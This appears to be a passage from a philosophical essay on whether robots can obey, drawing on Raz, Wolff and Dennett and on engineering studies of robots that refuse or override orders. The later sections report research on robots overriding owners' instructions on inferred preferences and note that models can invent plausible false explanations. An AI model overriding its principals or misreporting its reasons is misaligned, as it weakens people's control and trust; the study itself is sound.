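The philosopher David Gunkel objects to the slave model even for robots that nobody can wrong. In *Robot Rights* (2018), he argues that slavery also affects the masters and their society, and that mechanical slaves could have similar effects. Like Anderson's argument from Kant, this needs evidence about how people's treatment of robots changes them. But it doesn't depend on cruelty, because someone who is always polite to a household robot might still come to expect the same instant compliance from a waiter. Bryson has since stopped using the word "slave", which may improve how people talk about robots without changing whether they get used to being obeyed.

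Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk consider the dispute a distraction. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), they argue that robots are artefacts through which people live and act, not the kind of thing that can be granted rights. They would rather discuss biased systems, the loss of privacy and the exploitation of human labour. Their point about labour also casts doubt on Aristotle's picture of tools that work by themselves, since many apparently automatic systems depend on unseen people who label data.

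Birhane and van Dijk are more convincing about priorities than about what robots could ever be. Biased software harms people now, while the suffering of robots remains hypothetical, so they have good reason to address the software first. But that would not make it acceptable to force a robot with moral standing to serve, if one ever existed. To rule out such a robot, they need their philosophical premise about artefacts, which Walker, Petersen, Bales and Schwitzgebel all reject.

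### What the machine would have to be like

The positions depend on different facts about the machine:

| Position | What must be true of the machine | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson, on robots like Andrew | It can suffer, is aware of itself, or can want its freedom | Nobody may make it a slave |
| Anderson, on robots without moral standing | It is so like a person that abusing it makes people crueller to one another | People may use it but not mistreat it |
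| Walker | Its intelligence makes it people's moral equal | Nobody should own it or design it for labour |
| Petersen | It is a person, has wanted the work from the start, and can give it up | People may accept its service |
| Bales | It has moral status and wants only to serve | There is a strong reason not to create it |
| Schwitzgebel | It has humanlike moral standing but cannot stand up for itself | Nobody should build it, except in an extreme emergency |
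| Birhane and van Dijk | It is an artefact, and no artefact can have rights | The question of wronging it does not arise |

None of these writers infers that a machine has moral standing from the fact that it takes orders. They base moral standing on suffering, self-awareness, humanlike intelligence or personhood, and then ask whether a being with that standing may serve. Even Bales, whose servant comes closest to obeying in the strict sense, assumes separately that it has moral status. The objection from servitude therefore gives Bryson's critics a reason to worry about commanding some possible robots, but it doesn't establish that anything that obeys is a moral subject. These arguments leave open the possibility that a machine might take an order as a reason to act and still have no interests that anyone could harm.

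## What obeying an order requires

Whether a machine could take an order as a reason to act, and still have no interests of its own, depends on what taking an order as a reason involves. People say that dishwashers, dogs, toddlers and soldiers all do as they are told. Five conditions, which form a rough ladder from the easiest to the hardest, help to tell these cases apart:

1. *Cause*: the instruction makes the behaviour happen.
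2. *Interpretation*: whoever or whatever receives the instruction treats it as an instruction, which sets conditions for having carried it out.
3. *Alternatives*: it could have done something else.
4. *Reason*: it takes the fact that somebody told it to act as a reason for acting.
5. *Account*: other people can call it to account for having obeyed.

A robot can comply with an order without taking it as a reason to act or being answerable for what it does. Obeying in the strict sense requires taking the order as a reason, while moral agency requires being answerable. So Bryson's remark that obeying implies moral agency is true as a claim about meaning only if anything that can take an order as a reason is also answerable for acting on it.

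### From cause to interpretation

If a man shouts "Fall!" near an icicle and the noise brings it down, his order has caused what he ordered, but the icicle hasn't obeyed him. Many working robots come only a little closer to obeying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical industrial robot senses very little of its surroundings, cannot learn or reason, and follows a fully fixed script. A signal starts such a robot welding, and it may make the same movements even when the car door is missing.

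Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* defines a directive as a speaker's attempt to get a hearer to do something, whether by a mild suggestion or a fierce command. A description is supposed to match the world, whereas a directive is supposed to get the hearer to make the world match it. Searle illustrates the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up identical. If the man takes pork chops and the detective writes "bacon", the detective can correct his list. But if the wife's list says bacon, the man can't fix his mistake by changing the list to "pork chops", and has to swap the pork chops for bacon.

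A robot that interprets an instruction must check its actions against it, as the shopper does with his list. If it is told to bring four cups and has brought only three, it goes back for another. A basic dishwasher finishes its cycle whether or not the plates are clean, and only its owner compares the result with what she wanted.

Searle's definition describes what the speaker is trying to do but doesn't specify what the hearer must be like. If a driver orders a car to start on a cold morning, we learn something only about the driver.

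Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned how anyone could tell that a rule is guiding behaviour. In lectures of the 1930s known as the *Blue Book*, he distinguished a process that is merely in accordance with a rule from one that involves the rule. The numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 are in accordance with the rule of squaring, but also with any number of other rules. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagined a pupil who has learned to add 2 and gets everything right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way.

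The same difficulty affects robots. Suppose an owner tells her robot to clear the table after dinner, and it does so at eight o'clock every evening for a month. Its behaviour fits her instruction, but it also fits the rule "clear the table at eight". The first late dinner will show which of the two describes its behaviour better, although many other rules will still fit.

Wittgenstein held that following a rule is a practice people learn through training and correction, not one that needs a further inner act of interpretation. He compared it to obeying an order because people learn both in this way, and he said that he obeys a rule "blindly". On this view, a robot would not need to deliberate in order to obey. But the person who follows a rule blindly belongs to a community whose members correct one another and recognise the same mistakes. It is disputed whether a robot that people correct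 takes part in such a practice or is only something that the participants adjust.

### Being able to disobey

The robot manufacturer in Asimov's stories guarantees that its robots will obey. If obeying an order requires the ability to disobey it, this guarantee is self-defeating, because a robot that cannot refuse orders can only comply with them, not obey them.

This conclusion is premature, because "could have done something else" has several meanings. In a weak sense, a thermostat could have left the heating off, since it would have done so in a warmer room. In a more useful sense, the addressee could have done something else if it understood the order and was able not to carry it out. A dog that hears "come", looks at its owner and goes on digging seems to have that ability. Some laboratories have built robots that decline certain instructions, though what their refusals show is a separate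 matter.

Even in this stronger sense, obeying may not require the ability to disobey. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described cases in which a person acts freely although, unknown to him, something would otherwise have forced him to do the same thing. Suppose a soldier has an implant that would make him march if he began to hesitate. He doesn't hesitate, and marches because the sergeant told him to, so the implant does nothing. He has surely obeyed, though he could not have stayed where he was.

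The example suggests that the ability to disobey matters mainly as evidence. If a dog comes every time its owner calls, she can't easily tell whether the call gives the dog a reason to come or just triggers a response. She learns more when the dog weighs the call against chasing a squirrel.

### Because somebody said so

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), distinguished command from counsel by the reason the speaker gives. Someone who commands expects the hearer to need no reason beyond the speaker's will, while someone who gives counsel points to a benefit for the hearer. "Stay out of the kitchen" is a command to a robot, but "Stay out of the kitchen, because the floor is wet and your motors will short" is counsel. A robot that stayed out only because it had calculated the risk to its motors would be following good advice rather than obeying.

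Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, says that obedience is doing what somebody tells you to do *because* he tells you to do it. He distinguishes commands from both threats and arguments. A man who hands his wallet to an armed thief recognises the thief's power but not any right to the money. Someone who does as he is told because he has come to see that it is right is responding to an argument, which could equally have come from a friend or his own conscience. Wolff adds that any duty to obey is owed to the person who commands.

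Searle uses "order" more loosely than Wolff does. He says an armed robber can order his victims to raise their hands, because the gun gives him the necessary status. The two accounts are consistent if the victims can carry out the robber's order without obeying him in Wolff's sense. A robot that did what its owner said only to avoid a penalty would then also be carrying out orders without obeying in that sense.

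The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz tried to say what kind of reason an order is meant to give. Hart called it "content-independent", because it is meant to work "independently of the nature or character of the actions to be done" (quoted in Flanigan 2020, *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*). If a sergeant's order to march gives his men a reason to march, his order to halt would have given them the same kind of reason to halt.

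However, reasons that don't come from orders can also be content-independent. Flanigan discusses an objection by Paul Markwick, who points out that if causing unnecessary suffering counts against one act, it counts against any other act that causes it. A robot that avoids spilling things has a reason that applies just as widely, even if nobody ordered it to avoid spills. Flanigan accepts this point about reasons that come from the law, but replies that it is still informative to say that the law's demanding something counts in favour of doing it. Similarly, the important question about obedience is whether the fact that somebody gave an order counts by itself in favour of following it.

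Raz added that an order is more than another reason to weigh against the rest. In his example, a commander orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a tradesman's van. When a friend offers good reasons for disobeying, Jeremy admits that the friend may be right but says that it isn't his place to act on such reasons. In Raz's terms, the order gives Jeremy both an ordinary reason to take the van and an "exclusionary" reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), an obligation of this kind typically excludes at least reasons of convenience and ordinary preference, but it need not exclude all other reasons.

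This example uses invented numbers to show the difference. A soldier is ordered to move camp at night. The order counts 4 in favour of going, his tiredness counts 3 against, and the rain counts 2 against. If he weighs everything together, the total is 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and he stays. If the order excludes discomfort, he sets aside the tiredness and the rain, only the 4 remains, and he goes. Now suppose the road crosses a minefield, which counts 9 against, and the order does not exclude mortal danger. The total is 4 − 9 = −5, so he refuses, although he has taken the order seriously.

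Critics say that exclusion isn't needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that Raz's exclusionary reasons are just weightier reasons, or reasons that change the weight of others. Others say that an order creates a presumption against considering certain reasons, which a strong enough case can rebut. A single decision can't show whether an order excludes discomfort or merely outweighs it, because an order with a weight of 6 would also get the soldier out of his tent. But as discomforts such as cold and hunger accumulated, they would eventually outweigh the order and keep him in the tent, unless the order excluded discomfort altogether.

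In Asimov's story about a robot on Mercury, the Laws as written exclude self-protection whenever it conflicts with an order. This is close to Raz's idea of obedience, but the robot's brain only adds up forces.

An engineer could write a short instruction that makes a machine ignore its low-priority goals until it has carried out an order. Machines therefore seem able to have the structure that strict obedience requires. It is still unclear whether the machine takes anything as a reason, or whether only the engineer had reasons and the machine just has the resulting priorities.

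Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, relies on the standard distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that justifies an act, whether or not anybody thinks about it. A motivating reason is one on which somebody acts. The fact that a girl is drowning justifies her father in jumping in, even if he jumps without thinking. Similarly, designers can make a robot do what normative reasons require without assuming that it understands them. Strict obedience requires a motivating reason, because the order has to be the reason the addressee acts.

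Wolff argues that an autonomous person may do what another person tells him, but never because the other person said so, since he decides for himself what he ought to do. He can take advice as a mathematician takes a proof from a colleague, by checking it himself. On this view, someone who obeys is still responsible, because people cannot give up their responsibility, but he fails to use the capacities that make him responsible. That is probably too severe for ordinary life, in which sensible people obey a fire marshal without checking his reasoning. Even so, because Wolff's ideal moral agent never obeys, his account makes obedience look like a poor sign of moral agency.

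### Answering for having obeyed

Someone who takes an order as a reason to act still bears some responsibility for acting on it. Under the Nuremberg tribunal's rules, following a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it might reduce his punishment. The judges could therefore hold him to account for obeying.

The officer who gives the order remains responsible too. NDU Press (2017), which publishes for the US military's National Defense University, describes a chain of command in which each subordinate commander has his own responsibilities, while the superior "retains full responsibility" for the whole force. In this system, a subordinate's responsibility does not reduce the superior's.

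Being open to blame also involves a kind of relationship. Ho draws on P. F. Strawson, who argued that people normally expect goodwill from one another, and feel gratitude when they get it and resentment when they don't. In one of Ho's examples, Jane falls on the stairs and Charlie, a stranger, walks past without showing concern. Jane resents this, and Ho thinks she has reason to, even though Charlie may not have been obliged to help. If a cleaning robot rolled past her, she might be annoyed, but it would be odd for her to resent its lack of goodwill.

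Ho calls some robots moral agents in a "behaviourist" sense, which requires only conduct that people can judge as morally right or wrong. He imagines robots that can obey moral rules although they are not conscious and are not persons. Bryson's remark is much easier to accept if "moral agent" means only this, but the remark then has no connection with blame, because a robot could be a moral agent in Ho's sense and still be the wrong party to put on trial.

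### Five cases

The table gives a provisional judgement for each case. "Small child" means a child of about three.

| | Instruction causes behaviour | Interprets it | Could do otherwise | Takes it as a reason | Answerable for obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trained dog | Yes | In part | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Small child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Slightly, if at all |
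| Robot run by a language model | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Soldier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes |

A dishwasher clearly does not obey orders. A dog is a harder case because "sit" may be only a sound that has often preceded a treat. Something that obeys should care who is speaking, and a dog that sits for its owner but not for a stranger seems to, though it may only have learned which people carry treats. Guide dogs provide better evidence that dogs interpret commands, since trainers teach them to refuse a command that would take their owner into traffic. But even a guide dog may have no idea that its owner is entitled to give commands.

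A three-year-old can say "Daddy said I have to", and may follow the instruction even when nobody is watching and she would rather not. That is good evidence that she takes his word as a reason. Resnik and colleagues nevertheless say that a child of this age is not morally responsible for breaking a plate. But Wolff thinks that children have partly developed reason, and that people can hold them responsible to a corresponding degree. Parents ask small children to explain themselves, but often as practice for a responsibility the children don't yet have.

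A robot that uses a language model is the least clear case. Told to "put the milk back", it can work out that the milk belongs in the fridge, which nobody mentioned. By the standard of the shopping list, this looks like interpretation. Searle himself would disagree, because he concluded in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man in a room who gives good answers in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, without understanding any Chinese. Many philosophers and computer scientists reject that argument, and some reply that the whole room understands even if the man does not.

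Tests can also partly settle whether such a robot takes an order as a reason. Its owner could say "open the window", and then play a film in which an actor says the same words. A robot that acts on her instruction and ignores the actor's is responding to who spoke as well as to the words. She could also withdraw the order halfway through and see whether the robot stops. These tests can show that the order has the right role in producing the behaviour, but not whether that role is enough to make it a reason. Philosophers who think that reasons require consciousness will say that it isn't. The answer about accountability is clearer at present, because nobody can hold the robot itself to anything after a mistake, and people turn to its maker, owner or user.

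Even the soldier doesn't always obey in the strict sense. He may march because he fears punishment, or because drill has made marching automatic. Even then, unlike the dishwasher, he can be asked afterwards why he marched, and "I was only following orders" may or may not be a good enough answer.

The child who obeys her father is the best counterexample to the claim that obeying entails moral agency. She takes his word as a reason to act and is hardly answerable for doing so. The dog is a weaker counterexample, since it may only comply, without taking the command as a reason. A defender of the claim could reply that neither *really* obeys, but this changes the meaning of "obey", and the defender would need a reason for the change other than saving the claim.

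Dogs and small children can obey and are moral patients, so they are consistent with the separate claim that whatever obeys can be wronged. But they give it little support, because newborn babies and thoroughly disobedient cats are moral patients too, which suggests that something other than obedience explains why people have duties to any of them.

### Three readings of Bryson's remark

When Bryson writes that "the notion of obeying implied moral agency", she may mean one of three things:

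- *Entailment*: if a robot obeys, it must be a moral agent.
- *Presupposition or suggestion*: someone who talks about a robot obeying takes its moral agency for granted, or hints at it.
- *Effect*: hearing that robots obey leads people to treat them as responsible.

The case of the child shows that the entailment reading is false. Presupposition needs a different test, because what a sentence presupposes normally stays in place when the speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question. A speaker who says "Anna has stopped smoking" or "Anna hasn't stopped smoking", or asks "Has Anna stopped smoking?", takes for granted that Anna used to smoke.

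The word "obey" presupposes that somebody gave an order, but not that the recipient is a moral agent. "The robot did not obey" and "Did the robot obey?" both take for granted that somebody gave the robot an instruction, without taking for granted that the robot could be to blame. People would naturally say the first of a robot with a flat battery. The same holds for "Did the puppy obey?"

A hint is weaker than a presupposition, and a speaker can usually cancel it without contradicting herself. She can coherently say "The robot obeyed, but nobody could blame it for anything", but not "The robot obeyed, but nobody had told it to do anything". The word "obeyed" therefore carries at most a hint of moral agency. That hint depends on the setting, and will be stronger in a news report about a military robot than in the manual for a vacuum cleaner.

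"Disobey" suggests agency much more strongly than "obey" does. Saying that a robot disobeyed suggests that it understood the order and went against it, so the statement would be false or a joke if the robot failed only because its battery was flat. Bryson's objection would be more convincing if it were about "disobey". The Second Law may still introduce that word indirectly, because a rule that robots must obey invites people to describe every failure as disobedience.

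Bryson also denied that robots could kill, although in ordinary English even lightning and viruses kill people. She seems to reserve "kill" for those who can answer for a death, and probably restricts "obey" in the same way. That convention is sensible in a policy document meant to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that people who use the words differently are mistaken.

The effect reading survives all these tests, and only experiments can show whether it is true.

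### Should people talk this way about machines?

One response is to keep the word "obey" but require less of whatever obeys. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, a person uses the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, she assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the *intentional stance*, she treats it as having beliefs and desires, and works out what it would be rational for it to do. Few people could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a good player can predict it by assuming that the computer wants to win and sees the threat to its queen.

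The intentional stance also works for robots that take orders. If an owner tells her robot to lay the table and the forks are in the dishwasher, she can expect it to look there, because it "wants" to lay the table and "knows" where dirty forks go. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are genuine. On this view, a robot obeys if treating it as obedient is a good way to predict what it will do.

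John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended something similar in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He was willing to say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He thought that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He admitted that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, and expected it to be most useful for machines that people only partly understand.

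"Obey" is a difficult word under McCarthy's own test. Saying that a soldier obeyed conveys that he did what the order required, but it may also convey that he recognised someone's authority and can answer for what he did. The word may not convey either of those further things about a robot. The deflationary case for "the robot obeyed" is therefore strong in a repair manual, where readers need to know only what the robot did, and weaker in a courtroom.

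Other computer scientists were much warier of such language. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", the flattering names that researchers gave to parts of their programs. He said that a programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to demonstrate. McDermott proposed calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still persuade anybody that it understood something.

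The proposal works well for obedience. If a company has a procedure called OBEY, its engineers can rename it G0034 and describe what it does. It accepts speech from registered users, turns the speech into a goal, and puts this goal ahead of the others. That description covers a good deal of what Hart and Raz had in mind, so the original name did have some content. But nothing in the description suggests that G0034 is answerable to anyone.

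Edsger Dijkstra wanted people to stop using anthropomorphic terms for computer systems altogether. In a 1975 memo he called them a symptom of professional immaturity, and in *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science* (1988) he suggested that university departments fine undergraduates a quarter and professors five dollars for using them. His main worry was technical. People act in time, so those who imagine a program as a person try to follow it step by step, when they should be proving things about it as a mathematical object.

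Dijkstra also had a moral objection to the word "bug". He preferred "error", because "bug" suggests that a fault crept into the program while the programmer was looking elsewhere, which hides the fact that the programmer put it there. His complaint is very close to Bryson's worry about robots that obey, and it is weak evidence for the same reason. Dijkstra had long experience of programmers, but he didn't measure whether those who said "error" took more responsibility for their mistakes.

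McCarthy and Dijkstra were partly concerned with different tasks. Someone who has to predict how an unfamiliar robot in her kitchen will behave may need to ask what it is trying to do. Talk of the robot's good intentions won't help an engineer who has to prove that it will never close its gripper on a hand.

### Robots with reasons

A few writers take the language of reasons literally and draw moral conclusions from it. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) describes a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and that a mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it gets a protective coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely talk to the robot in this way, she can rationally consider it an agent.

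Hooker defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its physical causes. The robot can be an agent even if its owner knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. Hooker differs here from Dennett and Bryson, who connect freedom with behaviour too complex to explain in any other way. He also denies anthropomorphising the robot, since his definition of agency doesn't require feelings or other human traits.

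He then argues that people owe duties to such a robot because it is an agent, whether or not it can suffer. Its owner should not lie to it merely because lying is convenient, lock it in a cupboard against its will while it is behaving properly, or throw it out when she fancies a new model. The argument comes from Kant's idea that reasons are universal. If she takes certain reasons to justify overriding the robot's plans, she must accept that the same reasons would justify somebody in overriding hers. She would then be deciding both to carry out her plans and to let others prevent her, which Hooker considers a contradiction. (He doubts that people have any duty to make machines happy.)

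This fills a gap in the objections to robot servitude. "Because you told me to" is a coherent reason, so a robot that obeyed in the strict sense could be an agent on Hooker's account. Its owner would then owe it something, and it would be a moral patient even though it could not feel pain or pleasure.

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim 2019), a later version of the argument, leaves out the list of duties to machines but keeps the principle that agents must respect one another's autonomy. It also makes agency harder to achieve by requiring a robot to produce reasons for its actions that people can test for coherence. A man who avoids a bridge because driving over it makes him nervous has a reason, even if the bridge is safe. If a memory of an old accident makes him avoid it but he can't offer any reason, the memory is merely a cause. Hooker and Kim say that the output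 of a robot's neural network is likewise only a cause of what the robot does.

Language models produce reasons easily, so this requirement is easier to meet and less informative than it seemed in 2019. A model can give a plausible explanation for something it never did. The owner of the rusty robot would learn more by applying the protective coating and seeing whether the robot goes back to the dishes. If it still refuses, rust was probably not its reason.

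Hooker's agents are also not moral agents in the sense that worries Bryson. He thinks ethics would do better without the notion of responsibility, because physical and social causes determine what every agent does. When a robot goes wrong, he would have people repair it and perhaps make its designers legally liable, without asking whether the robot or its designers are "really" responsible. People could then owe duties to a robot that obeyed, even though it would not be to blame for anything.

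Obedience to unethical orders raises a further difficulty for the theory. Hooker holds that unethical behaviour is not action, because the reasons behind it are incoherent. On this view, a soldier who shoots prisoners on command has not acted, yet people most want to ask about obedience in such cases.

The basis for these duties is uncertain. Hooker says that people who *choose* to interact with a machine as an agent are committed to regarding it as one. He knows that relying on choice is dangerous, because people have often chosen not to recognise human beings of another race or religion as agents. He cites Alan Gewirth's argument that such a refusal is irrational, but isn't certain that it applies beyond humans. Without some such argument, an owner who never asked her robot why it had left the dishes could throw it away without wronging it, while her neighbour, who talked to an identical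 robot every day, could not.

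## Robots that question or refuse instructions

Hooker's household robot, which declines to do the dishes and gives its reason, is only a philosopher's example, but engineers have built real robots that refuse instructions. In a sense, a microwave oven does too. It won't start while the door is open, because a switch called an interlock keeps the power off. Nobody thinks this makes the oven more than a product. If a robot's refusal shows that the robot is more than a product, it must be because of how the robot arrives at the refusal or what it can do when somebody objects.

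### Checking an order before accepting it

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a program that lets a small humanoid robot, a Nao, reject instructions and explain why. They list five conditions that should hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

1. *Knowledge*: the robot knows how to do what the speaker wants.
2. *Capacity*: it is physically able to do it.
3. *Priority and timing*: it can do it right now.
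4. *Social role*: its role obliges it to do this for the speaker.
5. *Permissibility*: doing it would not violate any norm.

A robot might question or refuse an instruction to carry a tray upstairs for several reasons. It might never have learned to climb stairs, or it might have a broken arm or a more urgent job. The speaker might be a passer-by with no authority over it, or a child might be asleep on the stairs.

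The program handles an instruction in stages. It begins by working out whether the sentence is an instruction at all, since "Could you deliver the package?" has the form of a question. It then searches for a script that would achieve the goal, and if it finds none, the robot says that it doesn't know how. Next it decides whether to adopt the goal, using this rule:

*obliged to do X* and *not permitted to leave X undone* → *adopt X as a goal*

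The robot is obliged to do what a supervisor wants, except that only an administrator may set certain goals. The only principle in the demonstration that permits the robot to leave an action undone is that the action might harm someone, including the robot itself. Once the robot has adopted a goal, it starts to act, and if the attempt fails, it looks up the cause and reports it.

In the demonstration, the Nao is near an edge, and it sits down and then stands up when a person tells it to. When the person says "Walk forward", the robot replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeats the order, and the robot objects that it is unsafe. The person then says, "I will catch you." The robot says "Okay" and walks forward when the person gives the order a third time.

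The robot refused the order twice, at different stages of its program. The first time, it adopted the goal and began its script for walking, which includes a sonar check. The sonar detected nothing to stand on, so the script stopped and the program stored that fact. When the person repeated the order, the program used the stored fact to classify the walk as unsafe and never adopted the goal. The person's promise to catch the robot then created an exception to the safety rule. Briggs and Scheutz do not describe any check on whether the person was close enough to catch the robot or intended to.

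According to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, the Nao's refusal reverses the priority of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot puts its own safety before an order. A robot that followed the Laws as written would have walked over the edge the first time it was told to. But the Nao's caution need not be for its own sake, since a robot that refuses to walk off a cliff also protects the organisation that owns it from a loss, as Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) point out in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*.

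An article from the same laboratory in The Conversation states the robot's rule in ordinary English: if an action might cause harm, the robot may leave it undone. In the Nao's program, this permission works as a veto, because being allowed to leave a task undone removes the grounds for adopting it. The robot therefore never attempts a task it knows it may refuse. It lacks the discretion of a lifeguard, who may refuse to swim in a storm but may also decide to go in.

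The article gives everyday cases in which people would want a robot to be able to veto their instructions. A distracted owner tells a robot to run the waste disposal while there are spoons in it, or tells a robot car to reverse when the dog is asleep in the driveway. The article concludes that "robots must be able to disobey in order to obey". The car disobeys the owner's words but obeys the owner's likely wishes by sparing the dog. It can do both without having a view about the owner's authority.

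Briggs and Scheutz's condition about social roles addresses a different kind of mistake. Briggs and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to, and another that leaves the common room of a care home, where it is supposed to stay, because a resident wants help in her room. They also rewrite Asimov's *Runaround* so that the robot calls Donovan to say that vapours near the selenium would probably damage the robot. He replies that he and Powell may die without the selenium, and the robot goes ahead. Briggs and colleagues argue that people who work together usually discover misunderstandings by saying no, so a refusal is often a way of asking for a better order.

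### The fragile vase and the cash box

A robot that asks what an unclear order means may give the false impression that it is willing to obey. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students in the room. A typical robot asks whether the person means Alice or Bob. When the answer is Alice, it says that punching her is forbidden. But its question has already suggested that it was willing to punch somebody, and its refusal leaves unclear whether it would punch Bob.

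The robot was never willing to punch either of them. Its language software noticed an ambiguity and produced a question before the software that checks for forbidden actions had run. Jackson and Williams changed the order. Their program takes each possible meaning of the instruction and simulates it in a copy of the robot's model of the world, noting which meanings the robot could carry out without doing anything forbidden. What happens next depends on how many are left:

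- If several are left, the robot asks which of them the speaker meant and doesn't mention the others.
- If only one is left, it says that it assumes the speaker meant that one, and starts.
- If none is left, it explains what is wrong with each.

They tried the program on a simulated robot with two notebooks, a mug, a plastic vase and a fragile vase in front of it. The rules forbade the robot to destroy anything or to fetch the fragile vase, perhaps because it might break the vase. When told "Get the notebook," the robot asked which notebook. "Get the vase" was just as ambiguous, but the robot said that it was assuming the speaker wanted the plastic vase, explained that it could not get the fragile one, and went to fetch the plastic one.

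This is convenient for someone who wanted the plastic vase, but if they wanted the fragile one, the robot gives them the wrong vase and explains why. Jackson and Williams considered making the robot wait for confirmation, but decided this would slow down people acting in good faith. They would reconsider where a wrong guess could have serious consequences. They also mention that the speaker might see a third vase that the robot can't.

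Researchers showed videos to 80 Americans to test whether it matters to people that a robot refuses an immoral instruction instead of asking for clarification. In the videos, a man arrives at an empty office, decides that he deserves a bonus, and asks a Pepper robot to steal the cash box. In one version, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either because stealing is forbidden. Viewers of the refusal were less likely to think that the robot considered the theft permissible, and they also considered the theft less permissible themselves.

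Jackson and Williams measured the strength of these results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor was nearly 13,000 to 1 in favour of a difference in what viewers thought the robot believed. For a difference in the viewers' own moral judgement, it was about 19 to 1, which is still strong evidence. The experiment had no video in which the robot said nothing, so it can't show whether the refusal strengthened the viewers' objection to stealing or the question weakened it.

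The study gives a reason to be careful about inferring agency from what a robot says. The robot that asked about the green box was no more inclined to steal than the one that refused, since the same rule forbade both from stealing. They differed in when their software checked the rule.

### Serving an owner better by following fewer orders

So far the robots have declined orders because of harm or a prohibition. A robot might also have grounds for declining an order simply because its owner has made a mistake about what she wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse this case mathematically. They define a robot's *obedience* as the probability that it does what the human has ordered. Its *autonomy advantage* is the extra value, on average, that it produces for the human by acting as it does instead of following the order:

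*autonomy advantage = average of (value of what the robot does − value of what the human ordered)*

A robot that always follows orders has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0, so a robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

In a model by Milli and colleagues, a human knows what she values and a robot doesn't, but the robot can learn from her orders. She is "noisily rational", meaning that she usually orders the best option, and the worse an option is, the less likely she is to order it. They prove that a robot that acts on the best possible estimate of her preferences never does worse on average than one that follows every order. The two robots behave identically only if she never makes a mistake.

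A simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how this works. An owner has a fixed preference between A and B, and orders the option she prefers 90 per cent of the time. The robot knows this but doesn't know which she prefers, so it starts with even odds. An order for A is nine times as likely to come from an owner who prefers A (0.9) as from one who prefers B (0.1). Each order for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each order for B divides them by 9. After ten orders for A and one for B, the odds in favour of A are

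*9¹⁰ ÷ 9 = 9⁹ = 387,420,489 to 1.*

Even if the most recent order was for B, the robot brings A. Over a long period, a robot that follows every order brings the owner what she prefers nine times out of ten. A robot that estimates her preference brings it almost every time, though it follows only about 90 per cent of her orders. If the preferred option is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0, the second robot's advantage approaches 0.1 per order.

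An owner who got only 60 per cent of her orders right would eventually gain more, up to 0.4 per order. But the robot would take longer to learn, because each of her orders would change the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Even with the more reliable owner, the robot can override an order too soon. After two orders for A and one for B, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A, so a robot that overrides the order for B has a one in ten chance of being wrong.

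The enormous odds also depend on the robot's assumptions. Suppose that A is coffee, B is tea, and on the eleventh morning the owner has a sore throat. The robot's model treats her preference as fixed and leaves out her health, so the robot brings coffee with a confidence of 387 million to one. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about follows fewer orders than it should, and may do worse than a robot that follows all of them. A robot that considers irrelevant things follows more orders than it would with the correct model, but still gains an advantage in the end. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many considerations rather than too few.

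Some orders make no sense to a robot with a poor model of its owner's preferences. If the robot assumes that she always prefers either bigger cups or smaller ones, no preference its model allows would lead her to want a medium, so it will never bring one, however often she asks.

The robot may also be wrong about how reliable its owner is. In the example, suppose that the robot began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of B, and that the owner really gets 60 per cent of her orders right. Her eleven orders should then favour A by only about 38 to 1, too little to outweigh the robot's starting belief, so it should bring B. If the robot wrongly thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time, it brings A. Milli and colleagues show that a cruder method avoids this problem, in which the robot ignores its starting beliefs and picks the preference that makes the orders most probable. Here that is A in both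 cases. In their model, this robot is also at least as likely to follow a first order as any other robot that estimates preferences.

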